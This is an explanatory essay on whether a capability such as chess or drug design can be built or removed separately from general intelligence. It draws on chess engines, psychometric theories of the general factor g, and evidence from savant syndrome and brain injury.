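# Do narrow and general minds show that capabilities can be built separately?

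## What would it mean for a capability to be built separately?

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. One of the strongest, Stockfish, is free to download, and its developers say it is stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 points over version 18 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the gap between two players' ratings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives a rating of 3643 for the top engine of 2024 and 2882 for the highest-rated human ever, Magnus Carlsen in 2014. Engines and people earn their ratings in separate pools, so the 761-point gap is rough. Taken at face value, it predicts the engine would win about 99 percent of the points in a match.

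A chess engine can beat an amateur every time, but it cannot boil an egg or dispute a parking fine. The amateur can do both, and could also learn bookkeeping. If chess ability can be built alone, perhaps engineers can build any one ability, such as designing drugs, without the rest. Whether that follows depends on what counts as an ability and what "without the rest" means.

### Capability, breadth and level

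A capability is the power to do a kind of task to a stated standard, such as playing chess at grandmaster level. The standard matters because a child who knows only the legal moves can also "play chess". Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", and they insist that any test must specify both the questions and what counts as success. In their example, a man called Kevin may be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Testing him on vases from another dynasty is evidence of whether he can do this only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike.

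*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) puts a similar idea into a formula for language models. Let *m* be the score for a model's answer to a query *q* under a prompt *p*. The model has the capability if the average of *m* over many queries and prompts is well above a baseline τ and remains so when the wording changes slightly. The paper also distinguishes latent capabilities, which a suitable prompt or an adjustment to the model's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which the model would need training to acquire.

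One also has to decide what counts as part of the system. Harding and Sharadin count only the trained network as the model. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools. This choice can reverse the answer. For example, an assistant that can call a chess engine plays superhuman chess as a system, even though its network plays no better than it did without the engine.

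A narrow system performs well on one task or a few related ones and cannot take up others unless someone rebuilds or retrains it. A general system performs or learns a wide range of unlike tasks. There are many steps between the two. An influential 2023 framework by Morris and colleagues sorted AI systems into just "narrow" and "general". According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), two critics, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, replaced the pair with five levels. Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats generality as one dimension of an AI agent, alongside autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity.

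The phrase "performs or learns" covers two different things. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book on AI risk, recommends judging generality by how much a system learns rather than how much it knows. It gives the example of two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the routes to the shops and the office, while Beth studies the map. Alice may be quicker on the usual errands, but only Beth can find a new address.

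Breadth is also distinct from level of skill. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes the Morris framework, which grades a system's skill by the share of people it outperforms, from "competent" (more than half) to "superhuman" (everyone), and separately records how many tasks the grade covers. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is near the top of the scale for Go but is not competent at anything else. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) says that general intelligence requires both breadth and depth.

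An average score mixes how capable an agent is with how general it is. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) describes two agents that each average 0.625 over six tasks. The first scores 0.5 or 0.75 on every task, while the second does very well on four and gets zero on two. The items they failed suggest that the second agent is more general, despite its uneven scores, because it fails the difficult items, whereas the first fails every item from one subject.

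To fix this, they define generality by difficulty. If ψ(*h*) is the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that an agent solves, the area under that curve, Ψ = ∫ψ(*h*)d*h*, measures the agent's level (which the paper calls "capability"). The spread is *S* = √(2∫*h*ψ(*h*)d*h* − Ψ²), and generality is 1/*S*. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond has level 5 and spread 0, so it is perfectly general. An agent that solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 10 and nothing beyond also has level 5, but its spread is 5.

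The measure was applied to 48 people and 12 programs solving letter-series puzzles. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions reached a high level but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series of that pattern and missed easy series of other patterns. The measure's usefulness depends on its scale of difficulty. In a comparison of 419 programs that classify iris flowers, changing the scale changed which program counted as the most general.

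An ability profile is the pattern of one mind's or system's strengths and weaknesses across tasks. Burnell and colleagues propose profiling a system by the percentage of a human sample it beats on each of ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They took the faculties from research on people and warn that some may not matter for machines and that machines may have others.

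### Three claims about separation

People who say that a capability "can be separated" may mean any of three things.

- Separate existence: a system could have the capability without the others.
- Separate construction: engineers can build or train the capability on its own at a practicable cost.
- Separate removal: engineers can leave the capability out of a general system, or take it out, without harming the rest.

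A capability can be separate in one of these senses but not in the others, as an imaginary case shows. Suppose a table lists a sound answer to every sensible medical question of fifteen words, drawn from a vocabulary of a thousand. It would answer medical questions and do nothing else, and it breaks no law of nature, so separate existence holds. But there are 10⁴⁵ strings of that length. Even if only one in a million billion made sense, the table would need 10³⁰ answers, and a billion clerks each writing one a second would take about thirty trillion years. Suppose also that the only practical way to reach the same standard is to train a model on text of every kind, which also teaches it law and cookery. Separate construction is then false. If that model also uses the same machinery to read and weigh evidence for medical and legal questions, removing its medical ability would damage its legal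 ability, so separate removal is false too.

Showing that a capability can be built separately in one sense can also tell us about another sense. Building a capability on its own also shows that it can exist on its own. Removing chess from a general model shows that the rest of the model can work without chess, but leaves open whether chess can work without the rest. The removal may also only hide the skill. If the right prompt brings it back, then it was still there in the model, or "latent" in the terms of *The Master Key Hypothesis*.

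### The argument from the spread of profiles

Set out in steps, the inference from uneven minds to separable capabilities runs like this:

1. Some existing minds and machines have capability A to a high standard and lack capability B.
2. If a system has A to that standard and lacks B, then A at that standard does not require B.
3. So A can exist without B.
4. What holds for the pairs observed so far holds for every capability that engineers might want.
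5. What can exist alone can be built alone at a practicable cost, and can be left out of a general system.
6. So engineers can build any capability without the others, or leave it out.

The argument is sound as far as the third line. One example is enough to prove that something is possible, and a chess engine proves that playing chess at the highest level doesn't require the ability to cook or hold a conversation. The proof covers only chess at that level and the particular abilities the engine lacks. Showing that cooking doesn't require chess takes a second case, such as a cook who never learned the game. Psychologists call such a pair, A without B and B without A, a double dissociation.

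No list of examples, however long, can establish the fourth line. The list is also not a fair sample, because engineers had the most success with narrow methods on tasks that suited those methods. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* names chess, Go, shogi and floating-point arithmetic as tasks on which machines have surpassed people, and all of these have fixed rules and a result that a computer can check. The claim about every capability is false as it stands, because some capabilities contain others. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that an animal cannot find food unless it can recognise food. It is still an open question how many of the capabilities people care about are like chess and how many include large parts of general competence.

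The fifth line fails for the reason the medical table showed: a design can be possible and still be out of reach.

### Existing minds and possible designs

The absence of animals with only one advanced skill does not show that the skill requires a rounded mind. No animal is a chess grandmaster and nothing else, so before 1997 it would have been natural to conclude that playing chess that well requires broader abilities. That year IBM's Deep Blue, which only played chess, beat the world champion.

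The trouble is that natural selection produced the sample. In *The space of minds*, a November 2025 essay, Karpathy describes animal intelligence as a small region of a large space, shaped by the pressure to handle many tasks at once, often against adversaries, when failing at any of them can mean death. An animal that excelled at one task but couldn't feed itself would leave no descendants, even if its brain could work. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues add that resources are scarce, so if three situations are equally common and equally rewarding, a species that can handle the two easier ones is more likely to thrive than one that can handle only the hardest. Both accounts explain why narrow minds are rare in nature without assuming they are impossible.

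*The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) takes its title phrase from the philosopher Aaron Sloman. The space includes the minds that evolved on Earth, those that could have evolved but didn't, and every AI that anyone could build. People occupy a very small part of it because they belong to one species and their brains share a common plan. Today's language models form a second cluster rather than a random sample of the space. According to Karpathy, they were all shaped by imitating human text, further training on rewarded tasks, and market demand. If every member of a cluster shares a feature, that feature may be common to minds in general or specific to the cluster.

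This also weakens the case for optimism about separation. A vast space of possible designs probably contains one with almost any profile of abilities, including a brilliant chemist with no understanding of people. But that doesn't mean a known training method would find that design, or find it at a price anyone would pay.

### Correlation and the first principal component

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from test scores. The invented example below illustrates what such scores can show. Five people and one chess program each take three tests, marked out of 100.

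| Test-taker | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Chess puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Ben | 40 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Cem | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Dia | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Eli | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Chess program | 20 | 20 | 80 | 40 |

Correlation measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one falls in exact proportion as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1 (both rise in exact proportion). For the five people's vocabulary and arithmetic scores, we multiply each person's differences from the average of 50 on the two tests, then add the products to get 700. Dividing by 1,000, the largest total possible for scores with this spread, gives a correlation of 0.7. The other two pairs of tests also have correlations of 0.7. When every pair in a set of ability tests correlates positively, psychologists call the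 pattern a positive manifold.

The first principal component reduces such a table to one number per test-taker, a weighted sum of their scores with all the tests on the same scale. It uses the weights that spread the test-takers out most, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. Among the five people all the correlations are equal, so the weights are equal too, and the component ranks people just as their plain average does. It captures 80 percent of the variation in the table. Human test scores yield a similar summary dimension, the general factor or *g*.

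The contents of the other 20 percent matter a good deal here. Ana, Ben and Cem have the same average but different profiles. Ana does best on chess puzzles and worst on vocabulary, and Cem does best on vocabulary, but both get the same score on the component.

The chess program guesses on the five-option vocabulary and arithmetic tests, so it scores about 20 on each. Adding it to the group lowers the correlation between chess puzzles and either of the other tests from 0.7 to about zero. Adding a second copy lowers it to about −0.26, though none of the five people has changed. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that a correlation describes a population, that a population with a strong general factor can still contain a few very specialised members, and that with AI anyone can add copies of an odd agent at will.

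We also can't tell from a correlation alone why two abilities go together. People with larger vocabularies might be better at arithmetic because both abilities depend on one mechanism in the brain, or because people who went to good schools learned both. If schooling is the cause, teaching someone only arithmetic could improve their arithmetic without improving their vocabulary. To find out, researchers have to train people or systems on one task and test whether they improve on another. They call this improvement transfer, or far transfer if the two tasks are dissimilar.

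## Why do human abilities rise and fall together?

Like the five invented test-takers, real people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904, using school grades. Holden and Tanenbaum (2023) note in *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* that the pupils were British and that some attended private preparatory schools. Spearman concluded that "all branches of intellectual activity have in common one fundamental function" (quoted in *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors*). He allowed that this might be a group of functions, and thought that whatever else an activity needed was specific to that activity.

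### The positive manifold in human tests

*Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (Schmank, Goring and colleagues, 2019) analysed the scores of 1,112 Hungarians aged 12 to 90 on the fifteen tests of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ battery. All 105 correlations between pairs of tests are positive, ranging from 0.30 to 0.75 and averaging 0.50. The table shows five of the tests: defining words, mental arithmetic, copying patterns with blocks, repeating strings of digits, and searching for symbols under a time limit.

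| | Arithmetic | Block design | Digit span | Symbol search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Block design | | | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Digit span | | | | 0.45 |

These are tendencies with many exceptions. Vocabulary and symbol search correlate at 0.39, so scores on one test account for only about 15 percent of the variation in the other. Tests with similar content correlate more strongly, and the highest correlation in the data, 0.75, is between vocabulary and general knowledge. So psychologists usually arrange abilities in a hierarchy, with narrow skills at the bottom, broader abilities such as verbal and spatial ability in the middle, and the general factor *g* at the top.

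An equally weighted sum of the fifteen standardised scores captures 53 percent of the variation in the Hungarian data, and the first principal component, whose weights are chosen to maximise that share, must capture at least as much. This result is typical, since *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* both put the usual share at 40 to 60 percent. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) gives 40 to 50 percent for people, compared with 66 percent for the language models it tested.

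The pattern also appears far from British schools. For *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019), Warne and Burningham collected existing test data from non-industrialised populations, where they thought a trait peculiar to Western culture would be least likely to appear. They found a general factor in 94 of 97 data sets, according to Utah Valley University, where they did the work. In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, 217 adults in Ecuador took eleven tests, and every correlation between the tests was positive.

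Abilities correlate more strongly in some groups than in others, though. Kovacs and Conway (2019) report that tests correlate less among people of higher overall ability, a finding called ability differentiation. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that average scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between tests weakened.

None of this shows what links the abilities. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical index, from theoretical *g*, the brain mechanism that is supposed to produce it. Kovacs and Conway point out that any set of all-positive correlations mathematically yields a general factor, so finding one adds no evidence beyond the correlations themselves. General factors are also common outside ability testing. According to *Person-Centered Study of Cognitive Ability Dimensions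 Using Latent Profile Analysis*, they account for 40 to 50 percent of the variance in personality measures.

### One common cause

Spearman proposed that one quantity, which people have in different amounts, affects scores on every test. In the simplest version, a person's score on test *i* is λᵢ*g* + *e*ᵢ, where *g* is the person's level of the common quantity, λᵢ (the "loading") is how strongly the test depends on it, and *e*ᵢ is the part of the score specific to that test. If the scores and *g* all have a variance of 1, tests *i* and *j* correlate at λᵢ × λⱼ. If every loading were 0.71, every correlation would be about 0.5, the Hungarian average. Among people with the same *g*, the tests would not correlate.

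Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, illustrate a common cause with readings from several mediocre thermometers in different places. The readings rise and fall together because temperature drives them all, and a factor analysis would recover the temperature. The paper contrasts this with an economic index, which summarises how an economy is doing but doesn't cause any of it.

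Researchers have proposed many candidates for the common quantity, including mental energy (Spearman's choice), processing speed, brain size, neural plasticity and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. A common quantity is plausible because some properties of the brain could well affect everything it does. Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues (2021) mention one such property, the condition of the white matter that connects brain regions, in *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*.

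The main objection is that a century of searching has not produced an agreed candidate. Several of these properties correlate with intelligence, but none correlates perfectly with *g*. As some defenders point out, *g* does predict success at school and work, but an index can do that too. Kovacs and Conway give the example of socioeconomic status. It summarises income, education and social standing, but it does not cause a person's income to be high.

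### Thomson's sampling theory

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that correlations like Spearman's can arise without a common cause. Suppose the mind has many small elements, which Thomson called bonds, and each test uses a sample of them. Two tests that use some of the same elements will correlate, because a person in whom those elements work well will do better on both.

Test scores can correlate even in a population where nobody has a general ability. Suppose the strengths of 100 elements vary independently from person to person, each with a variance of 1, so knowing how strong one element is in a person reveals nothing about the other 99. A test score is the sum of the elements that the test uses. If tests A and B use 50 elements each and share 25, each score has a variance of 50. Only the shared elements make the scores vary together, so their covariance is 25,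 and the correlation is 25/50 = 0.5.

Two tests that each use 50 of the 100 elements, chosen at random, will share 25 on average, so the overlap of 25 isn't contrived. With ten such tests, every pair correlates at about 0.5, but the chance that a given element belongs to all ten is only one in 1,024. More generally, tests that use shares *p* and *q* of the elements correlate at about √(*pq*), exactly as if a common cause had loadings of √*p* and √*q*. Kovacs and Conway report that complex tasks correlate more strongly with *g*, which also fits this account if complex tasks use more elements.

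Different test batteries yield almost the same general factor, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* cites correlations above 0.95 between these factors. Defenders of a common cause can cite this as evidence, but sampling would produce much the same result. If two separate batteries each had fifteen tests, and each test drew on 50 random elements, their total scores would correlate at about 0.94, because each total comes close to a sum of all the elements.

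The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised three objections to sampling theory:

- Some very narrow tests, which ought to use few elements, correlate highly with *g*.
- Scanning a display and scanning one's memory seem unrelated but correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, which are plainly related, correlate only modestly.
- Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, whereas shared elements would seem to imply general losses.

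Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues doubt that the empirical claims behind these objections are robust. The argument from brain damage also depends on where the damage falls. In the example, losing the 25 elements that only test A uses would remove half the elements behind A's score and leave B's score unchanged. The digit-span result is harder to dismiss. Sampling theory can explain it if the two tasks share fewer elements than they seem to, but without an independent way to count elements, the same explanation could fit almost any correlation like that.

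### Mutualism

Abilities might also correlate because each helps the others to grow. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, by van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), took this idea from ecology. If lakes with good water also tend to have more kinds of fish and plants, a factor analysis of many lakes would yield a general factor of lake quality. This could happen even if no single substance made lakes good and the parts of each lake sustained one another. Similarly, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which let the child use that memory more efficiently.

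The model describes the growth of each ability with one equation:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ/*K*ᵢ

- *x*ᵢ is the level of ability *i*, and d*x*ᵢ/d*t* is the rate at which it changes over time *t*.
- *a*ᵢ sets how fast the ability grows.
- *K*ᵢ is the ceiling at which the ability would settle without help. It differs between people.
- *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. It is the same for everyone, and a negative value means that *j* hinders *i*.
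- Σ adds up the help from every ability *j* other than *i*. The total number of abilities is *W*.

The first half of the equation gives an S-shaped curve, in which the ability grows slowly at first, speeds up and then levels off at its ceiling. The second half adds the help. In the 2017 version, the ceiling is *K*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ*G*ᵢ + (1 − *c*ᵢ)*E*ᵢ, a weighted average of a genetic part *G*ᵢ and an environmental part *E*ᵢ, where *c*ᵢ is the weight on the genetic part.

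Growth stops when *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ*M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, the ability's own ceiling plus the help it gets from the others. In the main simulation there are 16 abilities, every *M*ᵢⱼ is 0.05 and the ceilings average 3. A person whose ceilings are all exactly 3 ends up with every ability at 12. If that person's ceiling for memory were 4 instead, memory would end up 1.14 higher and each of the other fifteen abilities 0.19 higher. The ceilings are independent, but each one at least slightly affects every ability, so the abilities correlate.

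Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues simulated 1,000 people under three sets of assumptions. With independent ceilings and no help, the correlations between abilities were close to zero. With ceilings that correlated at 0.5 and no help, which amounts to a common cause, they were about 0.5. With independent ceilings and mutual help, they were again about 0.5, and a single-factor model fitted the scores well. These results held when about 5 percent of the *M*ᵢⱼ were negative. In the simulation with mutual help, two people can have equally high scores, one because of exceptional ceilings for memory and the other because of exceptional ceilings for language.

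There is some direct evidence that abilities help each other grow. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* cites findings that a growing vocabulary improves reasoning about visual patterns, and vice versa. Studies that track growth give better evidence of causation than a single round of testing, but something else, such as good schooling, could still be improving both abilities.

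Gignac (2014) made the best-known objection in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*. If mutual help creates the correlations, they should be weak in small children and strengthen with age. In data on 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90, the general factor strengthened only slightly up to about age 10, and differences in the number of tests at each age could explain much or all of that rise. Gignac acknowledged that the study had important limitations. One possible reply is that in the 2006 simulations the general factor reached full strength very early, before average ability had started to rise. But time in the simulations doesn't correspond to years of age, so it is unclear whether two and a half counts as early. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues accept that a strong general factor in infancy would be a problem for their model.

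Gignac later argued that mutual help between abilities should leave some positive correlations between tests after one removes the general factor, and that in several data sets none remain. *Comment on "Residual group-level factor associations"* (2016) used simulations to show that the main premise is wrong. For example, when every ability helps every other equally, one factor accounts for all the correlations.

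Another complaint is that mutualism is not simple, since 16 abilities allow 240 values of *M*ᵢⱼ. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues answer that one can restrict the values, as they did when they set them all to 0.05, and that their model offers a clear mechanism instead of a "rather mysterious latent variable" such as *g*.

### Process overlap theory

Kovacs and Conway revise Thomson's idea in two ways. They name the elements that tests share most often, and they change how elements combine.

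The elements that many tests share are executive processes, which keep a person's attention on the goal and shut out distractions. Verbal tests also need verbal processes, and spatial tests need spatial ones, but both need attention. There are several executive processes, and no single one is needed for every test.

In Thomson's model the elements add up, so a strong one can make up for a weak one, but in process overlap theory weak executive processes act as a bottleneck. As an invented example, suppose that solving each test item takes both attention and a specific skill, and that someone stays attentive on only half the items. That person cannot score above 50 percent on any test, however good their vocabulary or spatial skill. If they stayed attentive on 95 percent of items, their scores would depend mostly on the specific skills.

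The bottleneck explains ability differentiation, since people with strong executive processes are limited mainly by specific skills, which can differ from one another. It also explains why a person's worst performances predict *g* better than their best ones do. And it fits research showing that remembering a list of words predicts intelligence less well than reading sentences and remembering the last word of each, which demands more attention.

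Troche and colleagues tested the theory on 228 young adults. If several distinct executive processes create the correlations, then different kinds of attention should explain different parts of them. The researchers measured sustained attention, selective attention and the speed of simple decisions, and gave the same people tests of reasoning, clerical speed and memory. All three measures were related to *g*, but they explained the same part of it, about a quarter of its variance. Taking them into account barely changed the specific links between reasoning, clerical speed and memory. That looks more like one shared influence than several overlapping ones. However, all three measures were reaction times, which may have made them more alike than the processes behind them. Troche and colleagues consider it premature to reject the theory, while Kovacs and Conway concede that their definition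 of executive processes is still too broad.

### Different causes, same correlations

These accounts disagree about how the mind works, but they can produce the same scores. Van der Maas and colleagues showed that a mutualism model whose interactions are all equal and a one-factor model whose loadings are all equal imply exactly the same covariance matrix, which is a table of how much each score varies and how much each pair of scores varies together.

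In the 16-ability simulation, each ability stops growing at (*K*ᵢ + 0.2*T*)/1.05, where *T* is the total of the person's 16 ceilings. Every score therefore has one part of its own and one part that it shares with all the others, as in the common-cause model, λᵢ*g* + *e*ᵢ. Any two abilities in the simulation have a correlation of 0.51. A common cause with loadings of about 0.71 gives the same correlation, and Thomson's elements give nearly the same one when each test uses half of them. Covariances alone cannot distinguish the simulation from the common-cause model, however large the sample.

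The equivalence holds only for certain versions of the models. For example, if each ability helps only the next one in a circle, no factor model gives the same covariances. Real data can therefore be evidence against particular versions. Schmank and colleagues fitted two models to the Hungarian scores, a hierarchy with *g* at the top and a network with direct links between tests and no *g*. The network fitted better, but its links were chosen using the data and it had 52 more adjustable values. Schmank and colleagues warn against comparing the two models directly.

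Even the correct model of the correlations might not show what an ability requires. Correlations reflect differences between people, so they miss anything that everyone has to the same degree. In the example with 100 elements, if the 25 shared elements were equally strong in everyone, tests A and B would have a correlation of zero, even though half the elements used in each test are also used in the other. So neither a low correlation nor a high one proves whether two abilities are separable.

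Correlations also don't show which abilities help which. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues simulated one ability that strongly helped all the others, then reversed the effect so that all the others strongly helped it. In both cases that ability had the highest loading on *g*. But someone trying to build it alone would get further in the first case, where it can grow without help from the others.

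### What each account would imply for building one ability alone

None of these theories is about engineering, so what follows is inference.

If human abilities rise and fall together because of a common cause, whether they can be built separately depends on what that cause is. Suppose it is something like the efficiency of the whole brain. Improving one ability by improving the brain would then improve the others too, so building an ability separately would require working on the part specific to it. That part could also be removed separately, but damaging the common cause would harm every ability.

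On Thomson's account, someone can build ability A without ability B by building only the 50 of the 100 elements that A uses, but they will also have built half of what B needs. If both abilities need all their elements, removing the 25 that only A uses disables A but not B, while removing all 50 of A's elements disables both.

Of the explanations, mutualism offers the least hope of building abilities separately. In the 16-ability simulation, an ability that grows alone stops at 3 instead of 12. To get it to 12, a builder would have to raise its ceiling or replace the missing help. Removing an ability may be easier. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues argue that a skill can need another while it develops and stop needing it later, as when practice makes a task automatic and it no longer needs short-term memory. Their growth equation doesn't include this change, so in the simulation, removing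 one ability would lower the other 15 from 12 to 10.

Process overlap theory implies that abilities can be built only partly separately. Any demanding ability would need some executive processes, which would also serve other abilities. Once those processes were in place, a builder could add verbal skill without spatial skill, or remove one and keep the other. The most uneven profiles should then appear where the executive processes are strong.

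All four inferences concern abilities that develop the way they do in human brains, but a chess engine reaches grandmaster level by other means. Even in people, choosing between the accounts requires cases where something changes one ability without forcing the others to change, such as training in a single skill, a localised brain injury or the uneven talents of savants.

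## How far can one human ability stand apart from the rest?

Correlations between test scores are tendencies, and a few people depart far from them. Some people who cannot live independently play the piano remarkably well by any standard. Some stroke patients who can no longer form a sentence can still do arithmetic. For such a person to show that one ability can exist without another, the first must be as good as it looks and the second must really be missing. It is harder to tell whether the first could have developed without the second, because the stroke patients had language for decades before losing it.

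### Savant syndrome

In savant syndrome, someone with a developmental disability or a brain disorder has a skill far above their other abilities. Treffert (2013) writes in *Savant Syndrome* that the most common skills are "splinter" skills, such as memorising bus timetables or number plates. Prodigious skills are extremely rare. One of Treffert's examples is Leslie Lemke, a blind pianist with a cognitive disability, who at 14 played back Tchaikovsky's First Piano Concerto after hearing it as the theme of a television film.

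Estimates of how many autistic people have such a skill range from about 10 to 63 percent. The lowest comes from a 1978 survey of parents by the American psychologist Bernard Rimland, as Treffert and Rebedew (2015) recount. In 2009, Patricia Howlin and colleagues combined parents' reports with test scores. *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* (Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron, 2014) and *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences* (Daniel and Menashe, 2020) both drew on a standard diagnostic interview with parents.

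| Survey | Autistic people | Evidence of a skill | Share with a skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rimland | 5,400 | Parents reported any "special abilities" | 10% |
| Howlin and colleagues | 137 | Parents' reports, or a peak on one part of an IQ test | 28.5% |
| Daniel and Menashe | 2,744 | Parents reported a current skill, leaving out memory | 26% |
| Meilleur and colleagues | 254 | Parents reported a current or past skill, including memory | 63% |

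The last two surveys both counted a skill only if it exceeded the person's general level and the normal level for other people. But over half of the group Meilleur and colleagues studied had a memory skill, so counting memory skills could explain much of the gap. Howlin and colleagues counted an IQ test score as a peak if it was at least one standard deviation above the population average and at least two above the person's own average.

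Savant skills seem to be much rarer among people with intellectual disabilities in general. Treffert and Rebedew cite a Finnish survey of 583 care facilities that found 45 savants, or about 1.4 per thousand people. A 1977 American survey found 54 among roughly 90,000 residents of institutions. Both counts depended on staff noticing and reporting the skill.

Treffert and Rebedew also describe a registry of 319 savants. It shows which skills people report, but not how common the syndrome is, because the cases arrived unsolicited. Among 281 people whose skill dated from childhood, the main skill was music for 25 percent, memory for 20 percent, art for 19 percent and mathematics for 11 percent. No category covers diagnosing illness, running a business or planning a long project. The definition of savant syndrome may partly explain this gap, since it requires a disability, and a doctor would be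 unlikely to consider someone who could run a business disabled.

### How much general ability a savant skill needs

Calendar calculation, or naming the weekday of a given date, is a good test case because it is narrow and has exact answers. It also requires few facts. An ordinary year lasts 52 weeks and one day, so a date moves forward one weekday each year, or two if 29 February falls in between. In an ordinary year, January and October have the same pattern of weekdays, so if 8 January is a Thursday, 8 October is too.

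O'Connor, Cowan and Samella (2000), in *Calendrical calculation and intelligence*, studied ten calendar savants with IQs from 50 to 97. Those with higher IQs named the weekdays of dates more accurately and knew more of the calendar's regularities, and the researchers concluded that the talent depends on intelligence. That conclusion holds better for how skilled someone is than for whether they have the skill at all. One savant had an IQ of 50, so the skill does not require average general ability. With only ten people, the strength of the correlation is very uncertain.

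Howlin and colleagues found that nobody with a nonverbal IQ below 50 met their criteria for a savant skill. The criteria may have helped to produce this apparent minimum, since a very high score on one part of an IQ test also raises the IQ. With looser criteria, skills also appear among less able people. Meilleur and colleagues tabulate a survey by the neurologist Isabelle Rapin that included 125 autistic children with an average nonverbal IQ of 46. Parents reported unusual memory in 44 percent of them, compared with 71 percent of 51 children whose average was 103. The skilled children in the first group may have scored above 50, and some parents may have meant only that their child's memory was good compared with the child's other abilities. These surveys therefore suggest that skills become rarer as general ability falls, but they do not establish a minimum IQ.

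Other comparisons also link savant skills to general ability. In the sample that Daniel and Menashe analysed, children with a savant skill had an average IQ of 96, against 76 for the other autistic children. *Defining the clinical and cognitive phenotype of child savants* (2017) reports that autistic children with savant skills had highly superior working memory and did better on tests of analytic skill than autistic children without them. But a study summarised in Simply Psychology's *Identification Of Exceptional Skills In Autistic Children* found no significant relationship between exceptional skills and intellectual disability.

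A savant with a low IQ score may also have more general reasoning ability than the score suggests. Treffert points out that IQ tests rely heavily on language, which is often a weakness in autism. In the Montreal group studied by Meilleur and colleagues, the 171 people who took a Wechsler test averaged the equivalent of IQ 87. The 150 who took Raven's matrices, in which people identify the missing piece of a visual pattern, averaged the equivalent of 108. Most of the people who took each test also took the other.

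Hughes, Ward and colleagues (2018), in *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, tested whether savants learn a new skill unusually quickly. They taught calendar calculation to 13 autistic savants, none of whom claimed to have the skill already, 10 autistic people without savant skills, and 35 people with neither autism nor savant skills. The online training lasted about 35 minutes and covered three rules for dates in 2015, such as that the same dates in January and October fall on the same weekdays. In a final test of 40 dates, the savants got about 74 percent right, the other autistic people 58 percent and the third group 77 percent. None of the differences was statistically significant.

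However, the savants were slower on the harder questions, taking 18 seconds on average while both other groups took 12. All three groups had done equally well on mental arithmetic beforehand, so Hughes and colleagues think the savants were probably checking their answers more carefully. In a separate set of questionnaires, savants reported a stronger need than other autistic people to get things "just right", which fits the idea that obsessive practice builds the skill. But the savants may have found the task harder, and a sample of 13 self-described savants is too small to rule out a modest advantage. Half an hour of training also can't show what years of practice would do.

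People without savant syndrome can also become very good at calendar calculation. Tes, a British magazine for teachers, reports that a professor was faster than all but one of six savants on dates in the twentieth century, and faster than all six on dates from 2079 to 2099. But the professor struggled to name years in which 1 March fell on a Wednesday, while the more able savants quickly listed these years in order. People using different methods may score similarly when naming the weekday for a given date, but differently when naming the years in which a date falls on a given weekday.

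The savant evidence fits the view that a skill with regular rules or stable patterns can grow far beyond a person's other abilities if they have a good memory and practise obsessively. Such a skill may not require the ability to hold a conversation or live alone, but it probably requires memory and some reasoning. Treffert goes further and believes that some savants know things they never learned, through a kind of inherited memory. That explanation is less necessary for calendar calculation, since ordinary adults learned enough rules in half an hour to answer three-quarters of the questions.

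### What a double dissociation proves

Researchers can also study brain injuries to see which abilities fail together. But a single patient who has lost one ability and kept another may prove little about how the two are organised. Suppose all thinking drew on one pool of 100 units, with arithmetic requiring 40 and conversation requiring 70. An injury that left 50 units would end conversation and spare arithmetic, even though both used the same pool.

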